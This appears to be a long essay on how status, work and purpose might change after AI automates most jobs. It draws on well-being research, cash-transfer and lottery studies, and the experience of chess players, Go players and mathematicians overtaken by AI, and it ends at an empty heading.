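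But *Where the streets have no name* found no effect of local incomes on Americans' happiness, either within a postcode or across areas like those Luttmer used. People said they compared themselves with family, friends, colleagues and people of their own age much more than with neighbours. Rich neighbours can also pay for better public services, raise local prices or give people hope of earning more themselves. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) tries to separate these effects from envy.

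Norway provides a cleaner test because only the available information about incomes changed there. In 2001, tax records became easy to search online, so anyone could look up anyone else's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29% afterward, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. People with poor internet access seemed unaffected, according to the American Economic Association. To check whether the 2001 recession had caused the change, Perez-Truglia also compared Norway with Germany, where tax records are private.

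Income rank may matter more to people's well-being than how far they are behind others. If you earn $20,000 and two colleagues earn $30,000 and $40,000, you rank third. If they get raises to $40,000 and $50,000, you are further behind but still third. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) used surveys of over 90,000 people in 109 countries and found that in 80% of the countries, well-being followed rank more closely than the gap or income itself. People at the top of their country's income ranking rated their lives about one point higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people at the bottom with the same income and circumstances.

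These are correlations, and the link with rank disappeared when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see. The link was about 80% weaker in the countries with the most civic engagement, and more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least.

Hirsch expected rank to matter more as countries got richer. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) tested this in 101 countries and found that relative income affected people's satisfaction less in rich countries than in poor ones, and less where people trusted one another. Abundance might therefore weaken the desire for rank, at least where trust survives, but no country in the data is nearly as rich as a fully automated one could be.

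### How AI could close the ways up

Ambitious people with no money can sometimes beat rich ones because talent is hard to buy. The Wright brothers ran a bicycle shop, yet they flew before Samuel Langley, who had government funding. In The Intelligence Curse, Laine and Drago argue that AI will end such victories because anyone with enough money will be able to buy as much talent as they like. Their argument, which began as an essay by Laine, covers the main ways people have risen from nothing.

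AI has made it easier to start a company, since a small team can now do the work of a large one, but it could later make founders unnecessary. Today a founder with an idea and no savings might sell half of a new company to an investment fund for $5 million. If the company becomes worth $1 billion, the founder's half is worth $500 million. Once AI can think of the idea and run the company, the fund can spend the $5 million on computing and own the whole company. The fund could also try hundreds of ideas at once.

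Laine and Drago think the era of human achievement in the hard sciences may end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. This already looks plausible in mathematics. Human achievement may last longer in laboratory science because experiments take time, but a scientist without money would still need to use somebody else's laboratory.

Writers and philosophers can be influential without being provably right. Keynes, Friedman and Hayek had more influence than Paul Samuelson, who dominated mathematical economics, because they offered people a way of seeing the world. But they were influential partly because genius was rare. If AI produces thousands of brilliant ideologies a year, no single one may attract much attention, especially one by a human.

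Politics is probably the safest route for the ambitious, since most people want human politicians and politicians make the rules. But voters who dislike politicians might prefer a charming AI avatar. AI could help outsiders by making campaigns cheaper, or it could help rich candidates if the most persuasive AI is expensive.

War has not been a good way to rise from obscurity since Napoleon, because modern armies need a huge industrial base. A brilliant tactician with cheap drones might still defeat a large army, and AI might make coups easier, but few people would welcome that kind of change.

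With all these routes closed or narrowed, Laine and Drago expect a static society. At best it would resemble a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well and ambitious people compete for standing among their friends. A child who asked why some family was powerful might hear that an uncle had been on the technical staff at OpenAI, much as a medieval child might have heard about an ancestor's part in a battle. In a worse version, a permanent aristocracy would rule everyone else, and most people would accept it, as most peasants accepted feudalism.

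### Whether society would stand still

New technology has repeatedly displaced people who thought their position was secure. Factory owners overtook landed aristocrats, and more recently a few start-ups overtook companies with far more money and staff. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to make a hugely popular chatbot with it.

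Laine and Drago can explain some of these upsets, because newcomers often won by having talent that older firms had failed to recognise or hire. AI would remove that advantage, but it might not fix the other weaknesses of large organisations, such as internal politics and a reluctance to undercut their own products. Newcomers could therefore still beat big companies, but they would need money for computing power, so one rich investor would usually be replacing another.

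The ranking of the rich would also keep changing, because patient savers would slowly overtake impatient ones, so "static" is too strong a word for the whole society. It is much harder to rebut the claim that someone with talent but no capital could no longer get to the top, though politics seems to be the main exception.

Laine and Drago also ask why anyone would care what a stranger does when AI is a better poet, artist and philosopher. Their argument is weaker here, because crowds watch runners although cars are faster, and people still follow human chess champions. If being good at something useful no longer brought admiration, people could set up contests that were never meant to be useful.

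New contests would also create more winners. In a town of 1,000 people who care only about wealth, one person is the richest. If they also care about singing, football, gardening and telling jokes, five people can each be the best at something. This works only if people respect the different contests. The town would still have a single ranking if everyone saw the gardening prize as a consolation for those who can't sing.

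### What could confer status instead

Scott Alexander lists Jeff Bezos, Bernie Sanders, Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton, among others, to show that people already have quite different kinds of status. Most of the kinds in the table below exist today but would matter more if careers disappeared. The entries are reasoned guesses, since no society has tried living without careers.

| Source of status | Who would rise | Who would fall |
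|---|---|---|
| Human contests | Athletes, performers and players whom people enjoy watching | Experts whose work was useful but dull to watch, such as tax lawyers |
| Beauty | Good-looking people, until medicine can give anyone the same looks | People who relied on a career to make up for plain looks |
| Charm and kindness | Good hosts, funny people and loyal friends | Brilliant but unpleasant people whom others tolerated because they needed them |
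| Family | Descendants of rich or famous people | Migrants, orphans and anyone who would once have made their own name |
| Office | Elected politicians, judges, and the heads of clubs and churches | Managers and officials whose posts no longer exist |
| Deeds done before AGI | People who built AI, made it safer or shaped the laws around it | Everyone born too late |

Surgeons, engineers and professors might lose the most, because their skill now gives them their income, social standing and much of their self-respect. A cheerful person in a badly paid job could gain, since a low-status job would no longer count against anyone.

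Some of these sources of prestige would leave more room for ambition than others. People can start a new club or sport whenever they like, but once AGI has arrived, nobody can add to what they achieved before it. If those earlier achievements became the main source of prestige, society would be as closed as one based on inherited wealth. Anyone can try to be charming, but they would have to compete with AI companions that never get tired or bored. Charm also works best in person, which fits Laine and Drago's prediction that ambition would become local.

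Keynes was more hopeful about this change. He thought that once getting rich no longer mattered socially, people would see the love of money as a rather disgusting illness and honour those who knew how to enjoy life. A few people would go on chasing wealth, but nobody would have to applaud them. This might come true for wealth that only buys goods, but it seems less likely while wealth also brings power, because people tend to flatter anyone who can do them a favour.

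### The fear of a "permanent underclass"

Some people in Silicon Valley have concluded that they must get rich before AI closes off the ways to do it. In one version of a joke mocking the AI industry's fears, quoted by Kyle Chayka in The New Yorker, Jayden Clark gave people two years to start a podcast if they wanted to "escape the permanent underclass". Clark told Chayka that people with these fears imagine a future in which anyone who has not already got in will have no other chance to climb.

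Jasmine Sun, who lives among highly paid AI researchers and founders in San Francisco, wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026) that most people Sun knows in the industry think the typical person is "screwed". The essay also points out that most economists and AI experts do not expect this outcome. But the belief could help bring it about, because a company that thinks AI will inevitably replace workers has a strong reason to race to build it first.

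In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander replies that the losers would be extremely rich. Amodei has pledged to give away at least a tenth of his wealth, so he argues that in a future where AI founders own galaxies, the worst a well-off person should fear is owning a single moon in one of them.

Alexander later calculated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million if the economy grew a hundredfold and shares grew with it. People with no savings could then live as well as they do now if donors and governments redistributed 1% of all wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. People also don't need a job at an AI company, because its employees' advantage is mainly their shares,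 and other people can buy shares too.

The calculation holds for food, medicine and most other goods, but not for the beach house, whose price has also risen a hundredfold. The $2.5 million buys no more of it than $25,000 does today. The calculation also depends on ordinary shares keeping pace with the economy and on somebody being willing to redistribute the 1%, across borders as well as within them. Alexander accepts that the transition could be very hard on people whose jobs disappear early and might outlast their savings, and he thinks it's worth saving for that. Beyond this, he thinks that going from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one would add little but pride.

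Alexander also argues that people who want to stand out should try to leave a mark on history instead. If humanity spreads across millions of galaxies, vast numbers of historians will study the few people who were alive when AI arrived, and those historians may have the whole internet of 2026 to work from. His example is St Veronica, who is said to have given Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. She now has churches and a feast day, while the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year has been forgotten.

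The example is less encouraging than it looks, because Veronica's story is not in the Bible and is probably a legend, while almost all the people who really did something kind in Jerusalem have been forgotten. Future historians would have far better records, but they would also have eight billion people to choose from, so lasting fame would itself be a positional good. The advice still makes sense for a well-paid programmer choosing between a dull, lucrative job and useful work. Useful work is worth doing even if nobody remembers who did it, and the programmer is already safe from poverty in most of the futures Alexander describes.

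### Whether inequality would hurt amid abundance

Researchers who combined 168 studies, with over 11 million participants in total, found that people in more unequal places did not consistently have lower well-being or worse mental health, as Marginal Revolution's *Economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health* (2026) reports. However, the researchers rated 80% of the studies at high risk of bias, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*. They also found that inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples, though a world of abundance might have no low-income people.

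This result is compatible with the evidence that people care about rank. Every country has a top, a middle and a bottom, however far apart they are, so a more unequal country doesn't have more people of low rank. If people mind their rank rather than the size of the gap, the poorer of the two families should be no more bothered when the richer one has 1,470 times its wealth than when it had 100 times. By the same reasoning, a government that narrowed the gap without changing anyone's rank would do little for people's happiness.

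In the comments on an essay by Trammell about wages, a reader worried that people might feel worse off if others' incomes soared while their own rose only a little. The reply was a guess that, for most people, much longer lives and a huge supply of amazing goods would outweigh any jealousy. That seems likely for someone who gains an extra century of healthy life. It is less certain for people born later, who would take long life for granted and notice only their rank.

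Their place might also be permanent, which none of these studies could test. People may accept a low rank more easily if they or their children have some chance of rising. But low rank might be less humiliating if everyone knew that it depended on what their grandparents had invested. Poor people today are often told that they should have worked harder, and nobody could say that if work made no difference.

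Happiness surveys also can't show what the rich might do with their power. People could be quite content in a country where a few owners choose the government and still have lost something many of them value. That is a reason to limit the largest fortunes even if nobody feels envious. The finding about civic engagement suggests a different way to make low rank itself hurt less, such as having more clubs, teams and local councils in which people can earn respect for something other than money. But the finding doesn't show whether joining in makes people care less about income or whether people who care less about income are more likely to join in.

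## What people do when they no longer need to earn

People get more from a job than money and rank. No society has yet done without jobs, but many people already live without earning, or could choose to. Researchers have studied how these people spend their time and how they feel.

### What a job supplies besides pay

The best-known account of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single textile mill. The mill closed during the Great Depression, leaving about three-quarters of the families with nobody in work. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied how the villagers were living. They found that people did less than before, despite having more free time. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men stood about in the street and could hardly say how they had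 spent the day. Women had lost their wages too, but they still had meals to cook and children to look after.

Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay, which nobody intends but everybody needs. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, describe them as follows:

- time structure, meaning a fixed pattern to the day, week and year;
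- regular social contact with people outside the family;
- shared purpose, the feeling of being useful to others as part of something larger;
- status, because almost any job earns more respect than having none;
- activity, because other people's demands get a person moving.

Hobbies and volunteering provide some of these, but Jahoda thought they rarely provide enough. She called the free time of people who lose their jobs a "tragic gift". Bähr (2022) quotes her remark that unemployed people "do not enjoy their 'leisure'".

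Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives more reason for hope about life without jobs. According to the theory, people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being effective at something) and relatedness (closeness to other people). A job can meet these needs and a bad job can frustrate them, but none of them requires wages. Jahoda's list has no equivalent of competence, though a researcher quoted in PsyPost's *New research uncovers the psychology burden of being unemployed* (2019) includes it as a sixth benefit of work. The two theories differ most over motivation. Jahoda thought people tend to be idle unless something outside them sets their goals. If she was right, giving everyone free time and a good income would not be enough.

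None of the people in the studies below live quite as people would after full automation. The table compares their situations in four ways that could affect how they feel.

| Group | Do others look down on them for not working? | Are their friends free too? | Is their income secure? | Did they choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Often | Mostly not | No | No |
| Lottery winners | Rarely | Mostly not | Yes, if the prize is large | Yes, they can keep working |
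| People in cash trials | Often, if they stop working | Mostly not | Only until the trial ends | Yes |
| Retired people | Rarely | Many are | Usually | Often, though illness or age limits force some out |
| Citizens of oil states | It varies | Some are | While the oil money lasts | Partly |
| Everyone after full automation | Probably less than now | Yes | It depends on who controls the wealth | No |

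### People who lose their jobs

Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe, to test Jahoda's list. The next table shows how far unemployed and retired people fall behind employed people on each item, measured in standard deviations. A gap of 0.94 means the average employed person reports more status than about 83% of unemployed people. The last column shows how many standard deviations better people's mental health tends to be when they have one standard deviation more of that item and the same amount of everything else.

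| What a job supplies | Gap for unemployed people | Gap for retired people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | No clear gap | 0.20 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear gap | 0.15 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each gap by its link with mental health gives a rough idea of what hurts unemployed people most. For money, this gives 0.73 × 0.20, or about 0.15, out of a total of about 0.46 for all six gaps, so lack of money accounts for a little under a third of the predicted harm. Status accounts for about a quarter, time structure for a fifth and purpose for a sixth. Social contact and activity add little.

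This calculation assumes that lacking these things makes people unhappy, but depression can also make someone feel useless or lose a job. Together, the six items explain only 19% of the differences in people's mental health. The figure for status is especially uncertain, because its link with mental health is much stronger in one common questionnaire than in another. Still, it seems clear that replacing lost wages would not undo all the harm of unemployment.

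### People who receive money without losing their jobs

Lottery winners, by contrast, get money and can keep their jobs. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, uses Swedish tax and employment records to follow about 200,000 lottery players aged 21 to 64. It compares people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts, so luck alone explains the difference in their wealth.

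Most winners kept working. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced a winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell at once and stayed lower for more than ten years, mainly because winners worked shorter hours. Winners were no more likely than anyone else to change employer or occupation. Their income from self-employment fell, so few seem to have used the money to start a business.

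A million kronor was only about six years' income for a typical Swede, so a young winner could not have retired on it. But even allowing for that, winners' earnings fell only a little. If earnings kept falling in proportion to the prize, an average earner would stop working only after winning about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million. Few people in the data won close to that much, so the true figure could be lower.

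In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winning $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the effect showed no sign of fading. Most of it seemed to come from winners feeling better about their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been due to chance. Winners did not usually squander their prizes, contrary to the popular story.

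Lottery winners become slightly more satisfied and stay that way. This doesn't show that people will be content without work, because most of these winners still had jobs or were old enough to draw a pension. The study of earnings is better evidence about motives, because people who worked only for the money should have cut back further when they needed it less.

Cash trials involve poorer people. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a programme that gave 1,000 Americans aged 21 to 40 $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, received $50 a month. Household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by around 40%. Only 58% of participants were employed, according to ACF, a US government agency, so many had no job to give up.

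People who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than those who didn't, and the share working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Households earned 29 cents less for every dollar they received.

Participants, who recorded their days on a phone app, spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time looking after children, exercising or improving their skills. They became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. They felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

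Some smaller trials found no fall in work. Vivalt and colleagues mention one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid about a thousand people $400 a month for nine months, and another that paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither had a clear effect on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reports that the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average in the 30 randomised American trials with published results on employment. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, finds that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it reviewed. But some of those programmes did not assign people at random. People often join such programmes when things are going badly, and some would have found work anyway.

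The trials are good evidence that a modest, temporary income does not make people stop working, but weaker evidence about a permanent one. A 25-year-old who stopped working for three years would need a job when the payments ended and would have to explain the gap to employers. Participants' friends also still had to work, so free time was worth less to participants than it would be if everyone had it.

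### Retired people and citizens of oil states

Retirement is closer to life after full automation, because it is usually permanent, most retired people have a pension, and many of their friends have stopped working too. It also lets researchers study the effects of having no job separately from the shame of it. Retired people in Paul and colleagues' data had far less social contact and activity than employed people, but their status was only slightly lower. *The need for work* (Paul and Batinic, 2009) similarly found, in a survey of 998 Germans, that employed people reported more time structure, contact, purpose and activity than students, homemakers and retired people, but no significant difference in status.

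The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives changed little, since they had not been working before. But they became more satisfied with life, while the satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. The most likely explanation is that the unemployed had been failing to meet the expectation that they work, and retirement ended that expectation.

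Retired people are a poor guide to what a 20-year-old would do without needing to earn. They have usually had a career, which gives them memories, savings and something to be proud of. They are also older, so illness and bereavement probably explain some of their lost activity and social contact.

Citizens of oil states have received money from birth, but surprisingly few of them live without jobs. Alaska's yearly dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019, is too small to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of similar states and found that the dividend had not reduced employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. By spending the dividend, Alaskans may have created jobs that hid a small fall in people's willingness to work.

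Gulf governments give their citizens much more, but largely through government jobs. Most Kuwaiti citizens who work have one, while foreigners do most of the work in private companies. A job with few duties still provides a routine, colleagues and a title, though perhaps not much sense of purpose. After full automation, governments could similarly pay people to attend offices where machines did the work. This might help people who miss their routine, but it would be hard to feel useful in a job that everyone knew was unnecessary.

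### Whether the harm would pass

Much of today's harm from unemployment comes from losing something that other people still have. An unemployed engineer may have to prove to an official that he is looking for a job, meets friends who talk about their work and dreads being asked what he does. People wouldn't ask that if careers no longer existed. Bostrom similarly considers the loss of purpose from shallow redundancy, in which people are not needed for paid work, a relatively superficial problem. He suggests that societies could solve it by developing a leisure culture, in which schools would teach children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for employment.

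If everyone had a secure income and nobody looked down on people without jobs, the gaps in money and status would disappear. Going by the figures for unemployed people, that would remove roughly 58% of the predicted harm. Most of the rest comes from lacking a timetable and a purpose.

The timetable a job provides is fairly easy to replace. Students earn no wages but score only slightly below employed people on Jahoda's list overall, probably because schools and universities tell them where to be and what to do. Choirs, sports leagues and evening classes do the same on a smaller scale. To replace a job's timetable, they would have to demand more than most hobbies do now, because someone who can skip every meeting without consequence gains little structure.

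Marienthal suggests that people might not set all this up by themselves. Most of the villagers were out of work at the same time, so they had company and less reason to feel singled out, yet many withdrew from village life. But they were very poor, afraid for the future and used to a life organised around the mill. Richer people who had grown up without expecting to work might do far better.

Even if the harm is temporary, the transition could be the worst time to lose a job, because the first people AI displaces will still have friends who work, and many will depend on benefits that other taxpayers resent. A 50-year-old accountant may never recover from losing the profession, even if a child born twenty years later will not miss it. As a partial remedy, a government could let older workers who lose their jobs to AI retire early on a proper pension, so that they are retired rather than failed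 job-seekers. This would suit a 25-year-old less well while careers were still available.

### Whether people need to be needed

A leisure culture might not replace the feeling that other people depend on you. In Paul and colleagues' data, this sense of purpose had a stronger link with mental health than any other item except money. Retired people had clearly less of it than employed people, even though hardly anyone blames them for not working. In studies that compared retired and unemployed people directly, the retired people had somewhat more, so removing the stigma of not working may also increase purpose a little.

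Homemakers earn nothing, but their families rely on them, and they did not differ significantly from employed people on any item in the list. There were few studies of homemakers, and some of the homemakers may have been on leave from jobs they expected to return to. But the result fits what Jahoda's team saw in Marienthal, where the women whose families still needed them seemed to cope better than the men. It suggests that people can do without an employer more easily than they can do without others who depend on them.

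Children, friends and neighbours could still provide this after paid work disappeared, but *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* gives a reason to doubt that they would. The essay, which its author describes as speculative, predicts that AI's most important effects will come from tools that serve people's interests too well, rather than from machines that threaten their survival. Such tools would gradually make people less dependent on one another.

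Suppose one neighbour drives another to hospital appointments and gets help with the garden in return. Neither enjoys asking for favours, so when driverless cars and gardening robots become cheap, both stop asking. Each gets better service and saves the other some trouble. But the favours were also why they talked every week, and each has lost someone who relied on them. Neither can restore the arrangement alone, because the other no longer needs the help.

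The same thing could happen with advice, teaching, nursing and comfort. AI might even replace people as company. *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI* argues that AI systems could become people's friends, romantic partners and social rivals. A lonely person might gain a great deal from an AI friend. But if a man turned to an AI whenever he was upset, his sister would have fewer chances to help him, and she might miss that even if he didn't.

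Needing others can also harm people. It keeps some with violent partners or cruel employers, and it has forced many daughters to spend years nursing a parent. In self-determination theory's terms, less dependence could mean more autonomy, and people would have chosen the relationships that remained. The rich can already pay for drivers, nurses and gardeners, and they still have friends. People might reasonably prefer friends who enjoy their company to friends who need their help.

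But even the rich live among people who need them, if only as employers, customers or donors, so their friendships don't show what would happen if nobody needed anybody. The evidence about people's sense of purpose also comes from surveys of people who grew up expecting to be useful. Children raised without that expectation might feel no loss, or they might feel that something was missing without knowing what it was.

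People could choose to keep depending on one another in some ways. Parents could go on reading to their children even if a machine read better, and an amateur football team could refuse to let a robot play in goal. Such habits would be easier to keep as a group than alone. If the goalkeeper stays at home, the game is worse for ten teammates, which gives the goalkeeper a reason to turn up. A team that wants its players to come can preserve that reason by not replacing them with robots.

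## What people do when machines do it better

Machines have already overtaken some highly skilled people at what they do best. They overtook chess players in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Go players in 2016. They are now overtaking mathematicians. Few of these people lost their livelihood immediately, so their reactions help to show what besides money had made them work so hard.

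### Chess since 1997

In January 1997, a few months before Kasparov's defeat, the international chess federation, FIDE, listed 22,742 rated players, according to OlimpBase. By 2025 it listed 502,209 (Friedel, 2025, *Chess Statistics Today*). Part of that increase came about because FIDE changed its rules to include weaker players. In the 1990s it listed nobody rated below about 2000, the level of a very strong club player (Friedel, 2025, *Historical chess statistics (1)*).

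The number of grandmasters is a better guide, and it has roughly tripled since 1997, from 558 to more than 1,700. Players keep the title for life, but even the 700 to 1,000 who still compete outnumber all the grandmasters on the 1997 list.

Chess.com had a million members in 2010, according to its *Chess Stats* page, and over 252 million by March 2026. Many of those accounts must be dormant, because *The Board Report* (2026), also from Chess.com, gives an average of 9.7 million daily users. The number of games still grew by 14.5% in a year. On 17 February 2026, people played 23 million games against each other on the site, according to *State of Chess* (2026).

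Strong computers clearly did not put people off chess, but that doesn't mean they made it popular. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) links recent growth to other events, such as Gukesh Dommaraju of India becoming the youngest world champion in 2024.

People also still watch humans play chess. The 2021 world championship had a peak online audience of 613,000, then a record for the game, according to Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021). Broadcasters have added AI to their coverage. In the match now under way in Geneva, it predicts the next move and estimates each player's chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026).

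Prize money for world championship matches, however, has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, or $5.7 million in more recent money, according to Chessdom's *Bobby Fischer’s unparalleled achievement*. The fund for the 2026 match is $2.5 million, according to UZA's *Sindorov* (2026). *How Much Money Do World Chess Champions Make?* (Pete, 2014) shows that the fund had already fallen to $1.5 million by 1995, so Deep Blue can't explain the whole decline. In 2025, 26 players won more than $100,000 in prizes, according to Firstpost. That is about one in thirty active grandmasters, so most of the others need another source of income, such as coaching.

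### Why Lee Sedol stopped playing

Lee Sedol of South Korea was one of the world's best Go players when he lost four games out of five to Google's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, after a 24-year career, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He explained that even if he became number one through frantic efforts, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

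Losing the top rank was only part of what AI changed for the Go player Lee Sedol. In 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he said that people used to be in awe of originality and that much of this awe had vanished since AI appeared. He had also stopped enjoying the game. In an MIT Technology Review article, quoted in a 2026 TalkChess forum discussion, he says that he learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art.

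Professional Go has changed in the way Lee describes. Professionals' openings shifted markedly after 2017, when they began to learn from programs far stronger than any human. They now train every day by reproducing the moves an AI suggests, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, plays the AI's first suggestion more than 37% of the time. Most of his moves still differ from it, though some of those may be nearly as good and others may be mistakes.

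Unlike Lee, Shin and his rivals have kept playing. Lee sounded more cheerful in March 2026, when he demonstrated a Go program in the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo. He spoke of "an era of collaboration" and said that AI could make Go easier to learn, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. But an AI start-up hosted the event, and he did not say that he enjoyed playing again.

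### What mathematicians say they are losing

Mathematicians had a much more sudden shock. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

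For some people, the main loss is the chance to discover something first. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire, an aspiring mathematician, describes a "profound spiritual crisis". Hampshire experiences discovery as contact with something sacred, and finds even learning old theorems moving because another person once discovered them. The essay imagines an author who starts writing a story. A demonic librarian then reads the author's mind, completes the story in a million ways and publishes the best version. The author might keep writing, but Hampshire asks why anyone would make them endure this.

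Some people devote themselves to a subject without expecting to be the best at it. At a panel during the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the host Steven Strogatz asked whether mathematics would still be fun if AI could solve problems, ask interesting questions and explain the answers better than people. Akshay Venkatesh replied that many of his fellow graduate students had been much better than he was, and that he had been happy to spend his life on the subject anyway (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026). His example is less reassuring than it sounds, because he went on to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. A student who is worse than every machine at everything won't later turn out to be among the best.

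Many mathematicians say their real goal is understanding. In a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, a number theorist explains that people care about the Riemann hypothesis because they want to know why prime numbers behave as they do. The essay describes a common nightmare in which AI produces a million-line proof that nobody understands. The first version of the actual proof had 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A version with 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter, followed five days later, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Even that version is still far from an explanation a student could follow.

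Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people will be able to keep up with AI's discoveries. In *Math after AI*, on Windows on Theory, he notes that quantum mechanics took brilliant people generations to work out, but undergraduates can learn it now because mathematicians and physicists found simpler ways to express it. AI could also find simpler ways to express its own discoveries. Barak used to love sitting with a blank sheet of paper and a hard question, and he shares other mathematicians' excitement and grief about AI.

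AI can also spoil people's attempts to understand something by finishing the work before they do. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) describes how a student, Sidharth Hariharan, and the mathematician Maryna Viazovska began translating Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions into code that a computer could check. Almost two years into the team's work, the company Math Inc. secretly finished the translation with its AI. The code had almost no value by itself, because nobody had doubted the proof. The team had wanted to understand the proof better and build tools for later projects, and feared that nobody would do this once the company declared the work complete. Math Inc. has since promised to share the credit and help improve the code.

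Baker quotes the mathematician Terence Tao making a similar point in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. People usually pose problems in pure mathematics for the new ideas that come from working on them, so an AI that solves one too early, without showing how, could do more harm than good. But an AI's solution can also give people ideas. Alex Kontorovich told the panel that a week after the Erdős result, human mathematicians used its methods to settle an unrelated question, the sum-product problem.

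A few days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Baker wrote that it felt like "an indescribable loss". Baker uses AI to learn new mathematics and calls it a fantastic tool, but thinks many mathematicians care less about theorems than about the feeling of illumination and the company of people who share it. A colleague, Josephine Yu, described research as a conversation with people across centuries and feared that machines talking to machines would now dominate it. She compared AI-generated mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by a favourite band, which she would not buy.

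### Salaries, students and reputations

Mathematicians also need someone to pay them. Avigad gives two reasons why universities do. Some students enjoy mathematics enough to specialise in it, and many more take courses in it because they need it for engineering, business or computing. AI can already do the homework in those courses, and engineering departments may stop paying for them if engineers no longer need the mathematics. Avigad finds the survival of professional chess "small comfort", because schools don't make every child study chess and few people can make a living by teaching it.

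AI companies offer another kind of job. One firm invited senior mathematicians to help train an AI for $185 to $400 an hour, according to the Boston Review essay. But the firm would own the results, whereas mathematicians normally give their discoveries away. The essay describes this freedom as much of the point of the profession.

Barak worries less about money because mathematicians have changed how they earn a living before. The Medici family supported Galileo, Fermat worked as a lawyer and Newton ran the Royal Mint. States have paid people to do pure research only since the seventeenth century. Mathematicians could again earn their living mainly by teaching, and Baker and the panel both expect good teaching and clear explanation to earn more respect than they do now.

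Young mathematicians have the most to lose. A supervisor could once give a student a known theorem and ask for a proof in a slightly different setting. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the panel that AI can now do such exercises, but that students still need the practice. Kontorovich compares students who hand their homework to an AI to someone who lifts weights at the gym with a forklift.

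Publications are also becoming a poor measure of talent. Baker reports that journal editors seem to be agreeing to judge a paper by its mathematics, regardless of how much of it came from AI. Hiring committees will then need another way to judge what a candidate can do. Vakil's department at Stanford has started interviewing applicants to its graduate programme.

A fall in the number of mathematics students could reflect budget cuts as much as young people's loss of interest. According to Boston Review, the United States lost about 200 places for doctoral students in mathematics in 2026 because of cuts to graduate programmes. Vakil thinks people who want such cuts are using AI as a pretext.

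### Which motives survive

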